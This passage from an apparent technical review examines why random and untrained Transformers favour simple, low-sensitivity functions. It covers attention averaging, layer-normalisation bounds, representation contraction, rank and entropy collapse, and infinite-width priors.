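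Averaging dilutes every bit and a hard-attention head ignores nearly all of them, so in both cases most single flips have little or no effect on the output. Additional layers give each input bit more routes to the output, which fits the rise in sensitivity with depth. An LSTM neither averages nor selects in this way. It applies the same update to every bit, and a changed state can alter all later states. Averaging, the explanation in this view's title, fits networks with small or moderate weights better than the large-weight networks in which the bias was first noticed.

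### How a single flip travels through the layers

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) develops the averaging argument into a theory of full Transformers. Without layer normalisation, one can trace the effect of flipping a single input bit through the network. Before the first layer, only the vector at the flipped position differs. Attention then passes about $1/N$ of this difference to every other position, and the residual connection preserves the full difference at the flipped position.

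If every constant equals 1, each layer adds the average difference over all positions to each position's existing difference. The average therefore doubles with each layer, and after $L$ layers the difference at any other position is

$$\frac{2^L-1}{N}.$$

For four layers this is $15/N$. Depth increases the constant, but the effect of one flip still goes to zero as the string grows, because the flip is never at the marker where the network produces its output.

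In a real network the constants can be very large. If attention scores lie between $-A$ and $A$, one position's share is at most $e^{2A}/N$. For $A=1$ that is about $7.4/N$, but for scores in the thousands the bound is above 1, and therefore useless, at any realistic length. Hahn and Rofin therefore proved a bound for the first layer that does not depend on the size of the scores. It applies to the sum of the changes in one position's attention weights when each bit of a random string is flipped in turn. For nearly all strings, this sum grows at most in proportion to $\log N$.

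The exceptions are strings on which flipping a single bit redirects nearly all of a head's attention. For example, a head that gives 1s very high scores can compute OR, which is 1 if the string contains at least one 1. On the all-zero string, flipping any bit draws nearly all of the head's attention to that bit. But random strings almost always contain many 1s, so no single bit in them has that much influence.

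Hahn and Rofin show that attention scores in later layers still need some limit on their size. Otherwise, if an earlier layer has computed a tiny difference that depends on PARITY, a later layer with huge scores can use it to select which of two positions to attend to.

### Magnification by layer normalisation

Layer normalisation provides another way around the $1/N$ limit, because it divides by the standard deviation of a vector's entries. If the entries are almost equal, a difference of size $1/N$ can become a large one. The magnification factor is

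$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the entries and $\epsilon$ is the small stabilising constant. With a common setting of $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, the factor can reach about 316 at each normalisation. Hahn and Rofin cite an earlier result that layer normalisation allows a Transformer to represent PARITY as $\epsilon$ approaches zero.

They define a network's total magnification on a string, $\mathrm{Blowup}(x)$, by taking the largest factor in each layer, adding 1, and multiplying across layers. They then prove that

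$$C\cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Blowup}(x)^2\big] \;\ge\; \frac{\mathrm{as}(f)}{\sqrt{N\log N}} - \frac{H}{N}.$$

Here $\mathrm{as}(f)$ is the average sensitivity, $H$ is the number of heads per layer, and $C$ grows with the size of the weights. PARITY has average sensitivity $N$, so the main term on the right is $\sqrt{N/\log N}$, which rises from about 4.7 for 100 bits to about 33 for 10,000 bits. A Transformer that computes PARITY therefore needs larger weights or more magnification as the input grows. The average sensitivity of MAJORITY grows only as $\sqrt N$, and that of FIRST is always 1, so the inequality implies no such increase for either function.

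Magnification makes a network fragile. All the entries of some vector must be almost equal, and a small random change to the weights will usually spoil this. Hahn and Rofin measure fragility by adding a random change $\Delta$ of length $\rho$ to the weights $\theta$:

$$L_{\rho,N} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\lVert\Delta\rVert=\rho}\big[(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_\theta(x))^2\big].$$

This quantity is called sharpness because a high value means the error rises steeply around the solution. If the width is more than 12 times the number of layers and the outputs are $\pm1$, then for very long inputs the sharpness is at least about $\mathrm{as}(f)/N$, however small $\rho$ is. For PARITY this bound equals 1, the squared error of a network that outputs 0 on every string. The result takes the length to infinity before $\rho$ goes to zero. At any fixed length, a small enough change to the weights may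 do no harm.

Their experiments used much shorter inputs, of 4 to 30 bits, and showed the same pattern. They trained ten Transformers for each function and length, kept the runs that had learned the function, and measured sharpness by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.02 to the weights. For PARITY, sharpness rose steadily with length. For MAJORITY, FIRST and the mean of the bits, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit PARITY, sharpness jumped just as the training error fell to zero.

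If small random changes to its weights destroy a solution, the solution occupies little volume in weight space, so random initialisation will seldom produce it. Hahn and Rofin offer this as an explanation for the low sensitivity of random Transformers. But their theorem covers only the neighbourhood of a given set of weights, so a claim about weights drawn at random from the whole space needed a further proof.

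### A positive constant in layer normalisation

Kövér and colleagues gave that proof in 2026, for Transformers in which all weights come from a fixed bounded range. They require the network to classify with a margin. An output of at least $\xi$ counts as 1, an output of at most $-\xi$ counts as 0, and anything in between counts as a failure. The same weights must work for strings of every length.

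When $\epsilon$ is positive, each layer's magnification is at most $1+1/\sqrt\epsilon$, so the total is at most $(1+1/\sqrt\epsilon)^L$ at every length. One flip can therefore change the output by no more than $K/N$, where $K$ is a constant that does not depend on the string. Every non-constant function has some string on which a flip changes the answer. To get both answers right with the required margin, the network's outputs must differ by at least $2\xi$, so

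$$2\xi \le \frac{K}{N}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad N \le \frac{K}{2\xi}.$$

Beyond this length, the network fails, whichever non-constant function it was meant to compute. This holds for every setting of the weights in the allowed range, so it limits what these Transformers can express, not just which functions are probable. Kövér and colleagues also bound the number of functions these networks can compute with the margin. The bound is the same for every input length, although the number of possible functions is $2^{2^N}$.

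This argument depends heavily on the margin. In the averaging network with $b=0$, the sign of the output is correct for MAJORITY on all odd-length strings. On nearly balanced strings, however, the output has size $|c|/N$, which falls below any fixed margin as $N$ grows. A network can therefore fail by this definition even though the sign of its output still computes a non-constant function.

The proof may also guarantee failure only for impractically long inputs. For $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ and four layers, the limit on total magnification is about $10^{10}$. The bound on a flip's effect contains this factor twice, once for the original string and once for the flipped one. Even if all other constants were 1 and the margin were 1/2, the proof would apply only to strings longer than about $10^{20}$ bits.

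### With the constant at zero

If $\epsilon=0$, the magnification is unbounded, and a Transformer can in principle compute sensitive functions at every length. Kövér and colleagues prove that Transformers with random weights almost never do so.

The proof starts with the last bias vector of each MLP layer, which is added directly to the input of layer normalisation. This vector has $D$ entries, where $D$ is the network's width. Strong magnification requires all $D$ entries of the sum to be almost equal, which imposes $D-1$ conditions on a random bias. The probability that the entries' standard deviation is below a small number $\eta$ is therefore at most of order $\eta^{D-1}$, which is tiny in a wide network.

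They then let $\eta$ shrink slowly with the length of the string, setting $\eta=N^{-\zeta/(2L)}$ for some $\zeta$ just below 1. If no standard deviation falls below $\eta$, each layer magnifies by at most about $N^{\zeta/(2L)}$, and all $L$ layers together by about $N^{\zeta/2}$. Counting the original and the flipped string gives a factor of $N^\zeta$. Attention still contributes its factor of $1/N$, so the output changes by at most the order of

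$$N^{\zeta}\cdot\frac1N = N^{\zeta-1},$$

which goes to zero. For large $N$ the change is smaller than $2\xi$, and the flip cannot take the output from one side of the margin to the other.

It remains to bound the probability that some standard deviation does fall below $\eta$. The proof has to cover about $N$ positions, and it has to do so for the string and its $N$ neighbours. For any particular string, the probability that a random network is sensitive there is therefore at most

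$$p_N = O\!\left(N^{\,2-\frac{(D-1)\zeta}{2L}}\right).$$

Kövér and colleagues first show this for random changes around one setting of the weights. They then cover the whole weight space with small cubes and apply the result in each one. Finally, they add up the failure probabilities over many strings and all lengths. With probability 1, a random Transformer has at least

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

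strings of sensitivity zero for all sufficiently large $N$. A wider network has a higher exponent and a deeper one a lower exponent, in line with the effects of width and depth that Bhattamishra and colleagues measured. Four-layer networks of three widths show how much depends on these numbers:

| Width $D$ | Exponent for $L=4$ | Guaranteed zero-sensitivity strings | Length from which $2^N$ strings are enough |
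|---|---|---|---|
| 129 | $128/8-5=11$ | $N^{11}$ | 67 |
| 65 | $64/8-5=3$ | $N^{3}$ | 10 |
| 33 | $32/8-5=-1$ | Fewer than one, so no guarantee | None needed |

The last column shows that "sufficiently large" is a real restriction. For $D=129$ and 20 bits, the formula would require $2\times10^{14}$ strings, but only about a million exist. The theorem cannot apply to this network below 67 bits, and the proof doesn't give the length at which it starts to apply.

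Only about 63% of uniformly random functions have any zero-sensitivity strings, whereas random Transformers with $D=65$ have at least $N^3$ of them once the strings are long enough. Kövér and colleagues use this comparison to answer the objection that low-sensitivity functions might just be more common. The comparison establishes a bias, but a constant function also satisfies the theorem, so we cannot tell from the theorem alone whether a random Transformer computes anything interesting.

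### What the proof implies for FIRST and MAJORITY

PARITY and FIRST have no strings of sensitivity zero, so almost every random Transformer fails to compute them on long enough inputs, provided the exponent is not negative. The same is true of any function that copies one bit or takes the parity of a fixed set of bits. Random Transformers fail to compute FIRST despite its low average sensitivity because its output depends on only one position, and with fixed weights that position's share of attention shrinks as the string grows.

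Hahn and Rofin reach a more favourable result for FIRST because they allow attention scores in the first layer to grow with $\log N$, which keeps the attention focused on one position. Kövér and colleagues instead fix the range of the weights before letting the length grow. Their result also does not rule out success with ordinary training, and Transformers do learn FIRST at moderate lengths.

MAJORITY has far more than $N^{11}$ zero-sensitivity strings when $N$ is large, so the theorem does not exclude it. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that weight settings that compute MAJORITY with a fixed margin make up a positive share of weight space. This seems hard to reconcile with their bound $p_N$. At each length, MAJORITY is sensitive on at least one string, such as a balanced one, and a random network is sensitive on that string with probability at most $p_N$. If the network is wide enough for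 its depth, $p_N$ goes to zero, so the share of weight space that computes MAJORITY must also go to zero. The same argument applies to every other non-constant function.

The bound also appears to imply far more zero-sensitivity strings than the theorem guarantees. At 100 bits, $N^{11}$ strings are only about one in 130 million of the total. Kövér and colleagues suspect that the true number grows exponentially, but leave the proof open. Because $p_N$ is the same for every string, the average share of sensitive strings across random networks is also at most $p_N$. The probability that more than half of all strings are sensitive is therefore at most $2p_N$. Even for $D=33$ and four layers, where the theorem guarantees nothing, $p_N$ falls almost as fast as $1/N^2$. So for long strings, nearly all random networks of this kind have zero sensitivity on at least half of their inputs.

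### Which random weights the proof covers

In the theorem, Kövér and colleagues treat the token and position vectors as fixed rather than drawing them at random. They do so because these vectors are often fixed in practice, and because learned position vectors for strings of unlimited length would require infinitely many parameters.

The main theorem assumes weights drawn uniformly from a bounded region. The appendix extends it to Gaussian weights, but only with a variance of $1/(20M)$, where $M$ is the total number of weights. For a million weights, the standard deviation is about 0.0002, roughly 280 times smaller than under Xavier normal initialisation in a layer of 256 units. Kövér and colleagues believe the result also holds for Xavier weights, but they have not proved it.

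Both theories cover encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. GPT-2 and other text generators use a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether their limits apply to masked models. A rough calculation suggests that the dilution is weaker with a mask but does not disappear. Suppose each of two masked layers averages equally over the positions it can attend to. After the first layer, position $j$ receives $1/j$ of the first token's signal. After the second, the last of $N$ positions receives the average of these shares, which is about $(\ln N + 0.58)/N$. For 100 tokens that is about 5% of the first token's signal, compared with 1% under a single equal average.

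### Random Transformers on 100-bit strings

Kövér and colleagues also measured the sensitivity of random networks directly, on strings of 100 bits. They used uniform weights between −1 and 1, Gaussian weights with standard deviation 1, and both Xavier schemes. For each scheme they drew ten sets of 10,000 strings and tested 50 new Transformers on each set, for a total of 500 Transformers per scheme. The networks had two to six layers and one to eight heads, with widths from 16 to 1,024.

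Under all four schemes, the vast majority of strings had sensitivity at or near zero. Average sensitivities clustered near zero, with a few higher outliers. These results extend the earlier ones from averages to whole sensitivity profiles. The bias also appears at a finite length and under Xavier initialisation, neither of which the theorem covers.

However, the networks had a small positive $\epsilon$, so the experiment does not directly test the theorem for $\epsilon=0$. The plots also do not distinguish constant functions from functions that depend on a few special strings, because both would produce a large peak at zero. Kövér and colleagues also did not compare these networks with versions that lacked attention. The measurements therefore confirm that random Transformers are very insensitive to single flips. But the claim that attention is the cause rests on the mathematical argument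 and on the comparison with LSTMs, which differ from Transformers in much more than attention.

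## View four: internal representations contract, and repetitive output may follow

Li and colleagues argue that a random Transformer turns its internal vectors for unrelated inputs towards a common direction, an effect they call contraction, and therefore predicts the same few tokens whatever it reads. Contraction starts in the MLP layers, and the averaging in attention strengthens it.

### A few tokens win too often

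Li and colleagues gave random tokens to untrained GPT-2-style models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and recorded which next token each model ranked first. In one test with 2,000 sequences, one token ranked first 58.5 times as often as the most common token appeared in 2,000 uniformly random picks. Some token usually appears at least twice in that many random picks, so the model ranked this one first about 6% of the time, compared with an average of 0.002% per token.

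They repeated the test with different seeds, the numbers that determine the random weights. The table shows how often the favourite came first at each of three input lengths.

| Model | Seed | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2, 12 layers | 42 | 2.60% | 4.85% | 5.20% |
| Small GPT-2, 12 layers | 43 | 3.00% | 5.25% | 6.75% |
| GPT-2 with 1.2 billion parameters | 42 | 3.95% | 6.20% | 6.35% |
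| GPT-2 with 1.2 billion parameters | 43 | 5.20% | 7.45% | 10.20% |

The preference grew with model size and input length but was much weaker in LLaMA-style models. The favourite differed between seeds, even though all seeds shared the same embedding and output weights, so the layers in between must determine it. In the small model with seed 42, the favourite also changed with input length. Traces of these preferences remain after training.

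The percentages count only how often a token ranks first, so they can make a small advantage look large. If tokens were sampled, even the top-ranked one would seldom appear. Other untrained networks can favour some outputs more strongly. *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) reports that large untrained networks tend to give a few classes high probabilities and all others almost none.

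### A shared direction in the vectors

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and two random vectors with hundreds of entries have a similarity close to 0. Li and colleagues found much higher values between the final vectors of unrelated sequences. They also averaged these vectors, and in 76 of 100 random models, the token favoured by the average was the one that the model most often ranked first.

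Moderate similarity is enough to produce a favourite token. If the similarity is $\rho$, a share $\rho$ of the variance in the logits is the same for every sequence, and the remaining $1-\rho$ changes from sequence to sequence. At $\rho=0.46$, the token with the largest fixed part starts about 2.9 standard deviations above the average logit, while the highest of 50,000 logits is typically about 4.2 standard deviations above it. The changing part makes up this difference in roughly 4% of sequences, which is close to the small model's results.

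To find the source of the contraction, Li and colleagues removed parts of a 12-layer model. They replaced the embeddings with random Gaussian vectors, so that no two sequences had a token in common. The mean similarity between sequences was 0.46 in the full model and 0.25 with only MLP layers. With only attention layers, it was 0.0001, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The output of the attention-only model was also not clearly biased towards any token.

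### How an activation function creates the shared direction

Take two inputs with similarity $\rho$ and a hidden neuron with Gaussian weights. The neuron receives a number $u$ from one input and $v$ from the other, and these numbers have correlation $\rho$. In a very wide layer, the similarity after the activation function $\phi$ is

$$g(\rho) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\phi(u)\phi(v)]}{\mathbb{E}[\phi(u)^2]}.$$

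The MLP's second weight matrix is also random and hardly changes the angle between vectors. If the inputs are unrelated, $u$ and $v$ are independent, so the numerator is the square of the average output. For ReLU and a standard normal $u$, the average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and the average squared output is $1/2$, which gives

$$g(0) = \frac{1/(2\pi)}{1/2} = \frac{1}{\pi} \approx 0.32.$$

ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the activations for any two inputs overlap. For inputs that are already similar, the formula becomes

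$$g(\rho) = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos\rho)\right).$$

Applying $g$ again gives a similarity of 0.49 after two layers, 0.60 after three and about 0.90 after twelve. Li and colleagues prove that the similarity keeps rising towards 1. With tanh, positive and negative outputs cancel on average, so $g(0)=0$ and unrelated inputs stay unrelated at every depth.

*Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) uses the same ratio, $\mathbb{E}[\phi]^2/\mathbb{E}[\phi^2]$, to calculate how much of a layer's output lies along its mean over all inputs. For standard normal inputs, the ratio is 0.187 for GELU, 0.120 for Swish and 0 for tanh. Everett's measurements on random layers were within 6% of the values this ratio predicts.

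For GELU, the ratio also depends on the size of the inputs. GELU is nearly linear around zero, so its asymmetry only matters for larger inputs, which layer normalisation produces. For the input sizes that Li and colleagues measured in the small GPT-2, the ratio is 0.11 with layer normalisation and 0.00008 without it. Without layer normalisation, contraction in the first layer would therefore be negligible.

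Everett found that in networks with one weight matrix per layer, subtracting the mean before the activation function slows the contraction but does not stop it, because the activation function then creates a new shared direction.

### How attention amplifies it

Li and colleagues explain the role of attention with a simplified model, in which one ReLU layer is followed by an equal average over $T$ tokens. After the ReLU layer, any two token vectors have similarity $c=1/\pi$. If each vector has length 1, averaging $T$ of them preserves the shared part, whose squared length is $c$, and reduces the squared length of the individual parts from $1-c$ to $(1-c)/T$. The similarity between the averages of two sequences is therefore

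$$\frac{c}{c + (1-c)/T} = \frac{T}{T+\pi-1}.$$

For 128 tokens this is 0.98, and Li and colleagues measured the same value. Replacing the average with a second ReLU layer gave only 0.49. If $c=0$, as with tanh, the result is zero for any number of tokens, because there is no shared part for averaging to preserve.

This model has no residual connections, so it greatly overstates the contraction in a real Transformer, where each layer adds its output to a running sum. Everett found that the second matrix of each MLP layer turns that layer's shared part in a new random direction. The shared parts of different layers therefore do not line up, and the similarity of the running sum is roughly a weighted average of the similarities of its terms.

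With GPT-2's usual initial weights, a rough calculation along these lines gives a similarity of 0.24 after twelve MLP layers, close to the 0.25 that Li and colleagues measured. Adding an attention layer that averages its inputs equally before each MLP layer raises the estimate to 0.49, compared with a measured 0.46. The mechanism therefore accounts for both the direction and the size of the contraction, at least for GELU and these weights.

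### Rank collapse

Li and colleagues found that in a transformer with only attention layers, the representations of tokens in the same sequence became more and more alike, while those of different sequences stayed unrelated. Each sequence contracts towards its own average, and these averages point in different directions.

In the extreme case, all tokens of a sequence have the same vector. This is called rank collapse, because the matrix of token vectors has rank one. *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) traces the idea to Dong and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that networks made only of attention layers collapse extremely fast as depth increases. Researchers later found that the collapse makes gradients vanish, which impedes training.

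In *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the cause directly. They subtracted the equal average over earlier tokens from each attention matrix in an untrained 48-layer LLaMA-style model. This removed most of the rise in similarity within a sequence. The model's gated MLP layers had slightly lowered the similarity, so attention was responsible for the rise.

The position of the normalisation also affects how fast the tokens converge. The original Transformer used Post-Norm, which normalises the running sum after every addition, so each attention layer has the same weight relative to the sum. GPT-2 uses Pre-Norm, which normalises only the input to each layer. The sum keeps growing, so later attention layers change it less and token similarity rises more slowly.

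Wang and colleagues also followed Post-Norm models through training. One trained normally for 40,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0006 but collapsed after about 2,600 steps at 0.0008. A fully collapsed network makes the same prediction at every position, so it can do no better than predict the overall token frequencies. The errors of the collapsed runs stayed close to the error of that prediction.

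### Entropy collapse

Attention can also fail in the opposite way. In entropy collapse, the attention weights have low entropy, meaning that each token attends to only a few others. At initialisation, those few are arbitrary because the network's parameters are random. The large-weight networks of Bhattamishra and colleagues, whose heads mostly attended to a single position, are an extreme example.

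Giorlandino and Goldt describe both failures with one theory. They write the standard deviation of the attention scores as $\beta\sqrt{\ln T}$, where $\beta$ sets the scale of the query and key weights. The highest of $T$ random scores lies about $\sqrt{2\ln T}$ standard deviations above the average, so longer sequences need this adjustment to keep the balance between averaging and selecting. They summarise the attention weights by the sum of their squares, $Y$, which is $1/T$ for equal attention and 1 for attention to a single token. One attention layer without a residual connection then changes the similarity between tokens from $\rho$ to

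$$\rho' = \frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)Y}.$$

With $\rho=1/\pi$ and $Y=1/T$, this is the same expression that Li and colleagues derived for two sequences.

For infinitely long sequences, the theory predicts a sharp transition. If the token vectors are unrelated and normalised, the critical value is $\beta_c=\sqrt2$. Below it, $Y$ is zero and attention averages. Above it,

$$Y = 1-\frac{\beta_c}{\beta}.$$

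At $\beta=1.8$, $Y$ is 0.21 regardless of sequence length, as if each token attended equally to about five others. For sequences of ordinary length, the change is gradual and starts at about half the critical value.

Teney and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment probably crossed this transition. For 100 tokens, $\beta=\sqrt2$ corresponds to scores with a standard deviation of about 3. GPT-2's scores would reach that at a layer-normalisation scale of about 3, and the experiment used scales up to 7. This is only an estimate, because the theory covers models without a causal mask and GPT-2 has one.

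### Which initialisations can train

Giorlandino and Goldt combine the attention formula with the ReLU formula, residual connections and layer normalisation, and follow the similarity from layer to layer. This gives them a trainability diagram for BERT, a Post-Norm Transformer without a causal mask. The diagram's axes are $\beta$ and the strength of the residual connection around attention, $\alpha$. This $\alpha$ multiplies the old vector before the layer's output is added, and a standard residual connection has $\alpha=1$.

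The diagram has three regions. When $\beta$ is above the critical value, entropy collapse occurs at any residual strength. Below that value, weak residual connections lead to rank collapse and strong ones allow the model to train. Deeper models need stronger residual connections to train, but the critical $\beta$ does not depend on depth.

They checked the diagram by training models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories:

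| Layers | $\beta$ | Residual strength $\alpha$ | Predicted region | Trained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | About 0.02 | 1.5 and 2 | Trainable | Yes |
| 60 | About 0.02 | 1 | Rank collapse | No |
| 12 | 1.8 | 1, 1.5 and 2 | Entropy collapse | No |

The runs with large $\beta$ used only 12 layers, to rule out rank collapse as the cause of their failure. The standard initial weights correspond to $\beta\approx0.02$, far inside the averaging regime. If the theory is right, usable Transformers start with attention that averages, and results from random networks with very large weights apply to a regime where training fails.

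In models with a causal mask, early tokens average over very few others and so stay more distinct. Li and colleagues found that the standard deviation of attention's output at position $i$ falls as $1/\sqrt{i}$, as expected for an equal average of $i$ unrelated vectors. Giorlandino and Goldt therefore expect rank collapse in these models only among later tokens.

The diagram predicts whether a network can train, not whether its function is simple. A trainable network can still contract its representations considerably, as the 12-layer GPT-2 does.

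### From contraction to simple functions

For a network that answers yes or no, contraction does lead to a kind of simplicity. Suppose the sign of a single Gaussian output decides the answer, and that the outputs for any two inputs have correlation $\rho$. Each output is then the sum of a part that all inputs share and a part that varies between them. If $s$ is the shared part in units of its standard deviation, the fraction of inputs that get the answer yes is

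$$\Phi\!\left(s\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With $\rho=0$, every network answers yes to half the inputs. With $\rho=1/2$, the fraction is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and with higher similarity most networks give nearly all inputs the same answer.

This also gives an intuition for the perceptron theorem of Mingard and colleagues. Two random strings of zeros and ones have a cosine similarity of about 1/2, so the number of ones among the outputs should be uniformly distributed, as the theorem states.

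Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, found the same pattern in untrained networks that sorted pictures of cats and dogs. Networks with tanh and average pooling usually split the pictures about evenly. Networks with ReLU and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region of a picture, usually gave nearly all of them the same label. More layers strengthened an existing bias but did not create one. Adding a constant offset to ReLU greatly reduced the bias.

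The argument is much weaker for language models, which choose among thousands of tokens. Li and colleagues measured token preference, not the complexity of the function. Even if a model chooses one token in 10% of contexts, it chooses other tokens in the remaining 90%, and the rule that assigns tokens to contexts could be very complicated.

The claim that contraction explains the compressible sequences from random GPT-2 models is therefore an inference. The main evidence is that activation functions with an average output of zero gave more complex sequences, as described earlier. Successive contexts in a generated sequence also differ by only one token, so their vectors should be more alike than those of unrelated sequences.

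But a token that wins 5% to 10% of the time would appear only five to ten times in a sequence of 100, too few to make the whole sequence repetitive. This view also has difficulty explaining the effect of the layer-normalisation scale. As the scale rises from 1 to 7, GELU's ratio $g(0)$ grows from 0.11 to about 0.30, so the MLP layers should contract the vectors more and make the output simpler, but Teney and colleagues found that complexity generally rose. Attention also stops averaging as the scale rises, which could make successive vectors less alike and outweigh the effect of the MLP layers, but nobody has measured this.

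An experiment could test the inference by averaging each random GPT-2's final vectors over many random prompts and subtracting that average from every final vector before the output layer. If the shared direction causes the repetition, the LZ complexity of greedily decoded output should be much higher with the subtraction than without it, while subtracting a random vector of the same length should have little effect. A further run could subtract the average of the earlier vectors in the same sequence, to separate contraction within a sequence from contraction between sequences. If neither subtraction made the output less repetitive, a more likely cause would be the slight advantage that residual connections give to the latest token.

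## Does the prior of a whole Transformer follow from its parts?

Teney and colleagues conclude that Transformers inherit their bias from their building blocks. This could mean that one can calculate the whole network's prior from its components, that each component has a separate effect and these effects add up, or that a component has the same effect in a Transformer as in an MLP. The evidence for the first claim is good, at least in an idealised limit, but the evidence for the other two is poor.

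### Calculating the prior in the infinite-width limit

If the layers of a random network are very wide, its outputs on any finite list of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Such a distribution with mean zero depends only on its covariances, so a table of similarities between inputs contains the whole prior. For a Transformer, the table needs an entry for every pair of positions. Write $K_{ab}(x,x')$ for the covariance between the vector at position $a$ of sequence $x$ and the vector at position $b$ of sequence $x'$. Each component turns the old table into a new one:

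| Component | New entry for positions $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|
| Activation function $\phi$ | $\mathbb{E}[\phi(u)\phi(v)]$, where $u$ and $v$ are Gaussian with the old covariances |
| Layer normalisation | $K_{ab}(x,x')\,/\sqrt{K_{aa}(x,x)\,K_{bb}(x',x')}$ |
| Residual connection | The entry before the layer plus the entry after it |
| Attention | $\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}(x,x')\;\mathbb{E}[A_{ai}(x)\,A_{bj}(x')]$ |

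Applying these steps in the order of the layers gives the prior of the whole network.

The attention step comes from Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Infinite attention*. $A_{ai}(x)$ is the share of attention that position $a$ gives to position $i$, which is the softmax of random scores $G_{ai}(x)$. With all weight scales set to one, the scores are Gaussian with covariance

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{ai}(x)\,G_{bj}(x')] = K_{ab}(x,x')\,K_{ij}(x,x').$$

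Two scores are therefore closely related only if the tokens that attend are similar and the tokens they attend to are similar as well.

This step is exact only with infinitely many heads. Suppose one head reads two unrelated tokens whose values have variance 1. Once the weights fix the attention shares $A_1$ and $A_2$, the head's output is Gaussian with variance $A_1^2+A_2^2$. This variance is 1/2 if the shares are equal and close to 1 if one token gets nearly all the attention. Every entry of the output vector uses the same two shares, so widening the layer does not average this randomness away. Over many draws of the weights, the output is therefore a mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians, which is not itself Gaussian. Adding heads averages out the randomness, and the variance settles at about 0.64 if the scores have variance 1. Hron and colleagues saw this in simulations of very wide layers,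 where the output was clearly non-Gaussian with one head and close to Gaussian with 100.

Real Transformers have few heads, 12 in the small GPT-2. *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi, 2025) derives the exact limit for any fixed number of heads. In this limit, the scores are Gaussian and independent of the values, and the output is Gaussian given the scores. One can therefore still calculate the output's distribution from the parts, by drawing the scores first and then applying the Gaussian formula. In the paper's simulations with four tokens, this prediction was already accurate at a width of 256, with either 1 or 256 heads. The proof covers only a single layer. In a deep network, the table that enters the second layer would itself be random, and the paper leaves that case open. The correction for having few heads is probably small at GPT-2's usual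 initial weights, because the attention shares are then nearly equal in every draw.

The softmax causes a more practical problem, since the expectation in the attention step has no closed formula. Hron and colleagues replaced the softmax with simpler functions, including the identity, which uses the scores directly as weights. The new entry is then

$$K_{ab}(x,x')\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}(x,x')^2.$$

But this replacement changes the prior. If the tokens in a sequence are unrelated, equal averaging gives every position the same vector, while the formula above leaves the tokens unrelated, because $K_{ab}$ is still zero whenever $a$ and $b$ differ. The replacement therefore removes the averaging that two of the four views depend on. An earlier theory kept the softmax but divided the scores by $d_k$ instead of $\sqrt{d_k}$. Unless the query and key weights are identical, the scores then vanish as the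 network gets wider, and attention becomes a plain average.

So in this limit the prior follows from the parts, provided we also know the weight scales, the order of the layers and the length of the input. But each step requires the whole table, because one number per component, such as a preferred level of complexity, is not enough to work out what the next component will do.

### What the calculated prior favours

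*Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers* (Lavie, Gur-Ari and Ringel, 2024) uses this limit to study which functions the prior makes easy to learn. The model has one attention layer and one MLP layer, with no residual connections or layer normalisation. It takes $L$ context tokens and one final token as input and predicts the next token.

A random function from a Gaussian prior is a sum of fixed basis functions with independent random sizes. The variance of each size is that basis function's share of the prior, and the shares sum to about 1. If a function has share $\lambda$ and the training noise has variance $\sigma^2$, a network that has seen $N$ examples learns a fraction

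$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\sigma^2/N}$$

of it. Learning the function therefore takes about $\sigma^2/\lambda$ examples.

The model applies the same weights at every context position and draws the position vectors independently from one distribution. Reordering the context tokens of all inputs in the same way therefore leaves the table unchanged. If the data have the same symmetry, functions that reordering turns into one another must have equal shares. A family of $m$ independent functions of this kind can then have at most $1/m$ each. For 20 context bits, the families have these sizes:

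| What the function depends on | Size of the family | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| How many ones there are | 1 | 1 |
| Differences between single positions | 19 | 1/19 |
| Differences between pairs of positions | 170 | 1/170 |
| Differences between triples of positions | 950 | 1/950 |

For groups of $k$ positions, the size grows as $L^k$, so the number of examples needed grows at least that fast. Lavie and colleagues conclude that Transformers favour functions that change little when the tokens are reordered.

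Of the functions discussed earlier, the bound penalises FIRST, because 95% of FIRST's variance at 20 bits lies in the family of 19. It does not penalise MAJORITY or PARITY, because reordering the bits never changes the value of either function. The symmetry argument gives only an upper limit on each share, so we need the sensitivity results to see that PARITY's actual share is tiny.

Fully connected networks differ in that reversing the sign of any single input also leaves their prior unchanged, which puts all $L$ linear functions of the inputs in one family. Learning even the plain average of the tokens then takes a number of examples proportional to $L$. A softmax Transformer needs only a fixed number for the sequence task that Lavie and colleagues studied. This advantage comes from sharing weights across positions, which the small MLPs of Teney and colleagues do not do.

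The calculation also predicted the outputs of a finite network quite well, even on sequences from outside the training distribution. Lavie and colleagues trained this network, which used linear attention, by ordinary gradient descent on 8,000 sequences. In separate measurements with softmax attention, the shares fell with context length at exactly the slowest rate the bound allows.

Natural language is not symmetric under reordering, but Lavie and colleagues found an approximate symmetry in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. If the symmetry were exact, the correlation between two tokens would not depend on how far apart they are. The measured correlations came fairly close to this. The analysis covers only correlations between pairs of tokens, so it misses most of the effects of word order. The model is also simpler than GPT-2. With several layers and a causal mask, the prior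 no longer treats all positions alike.

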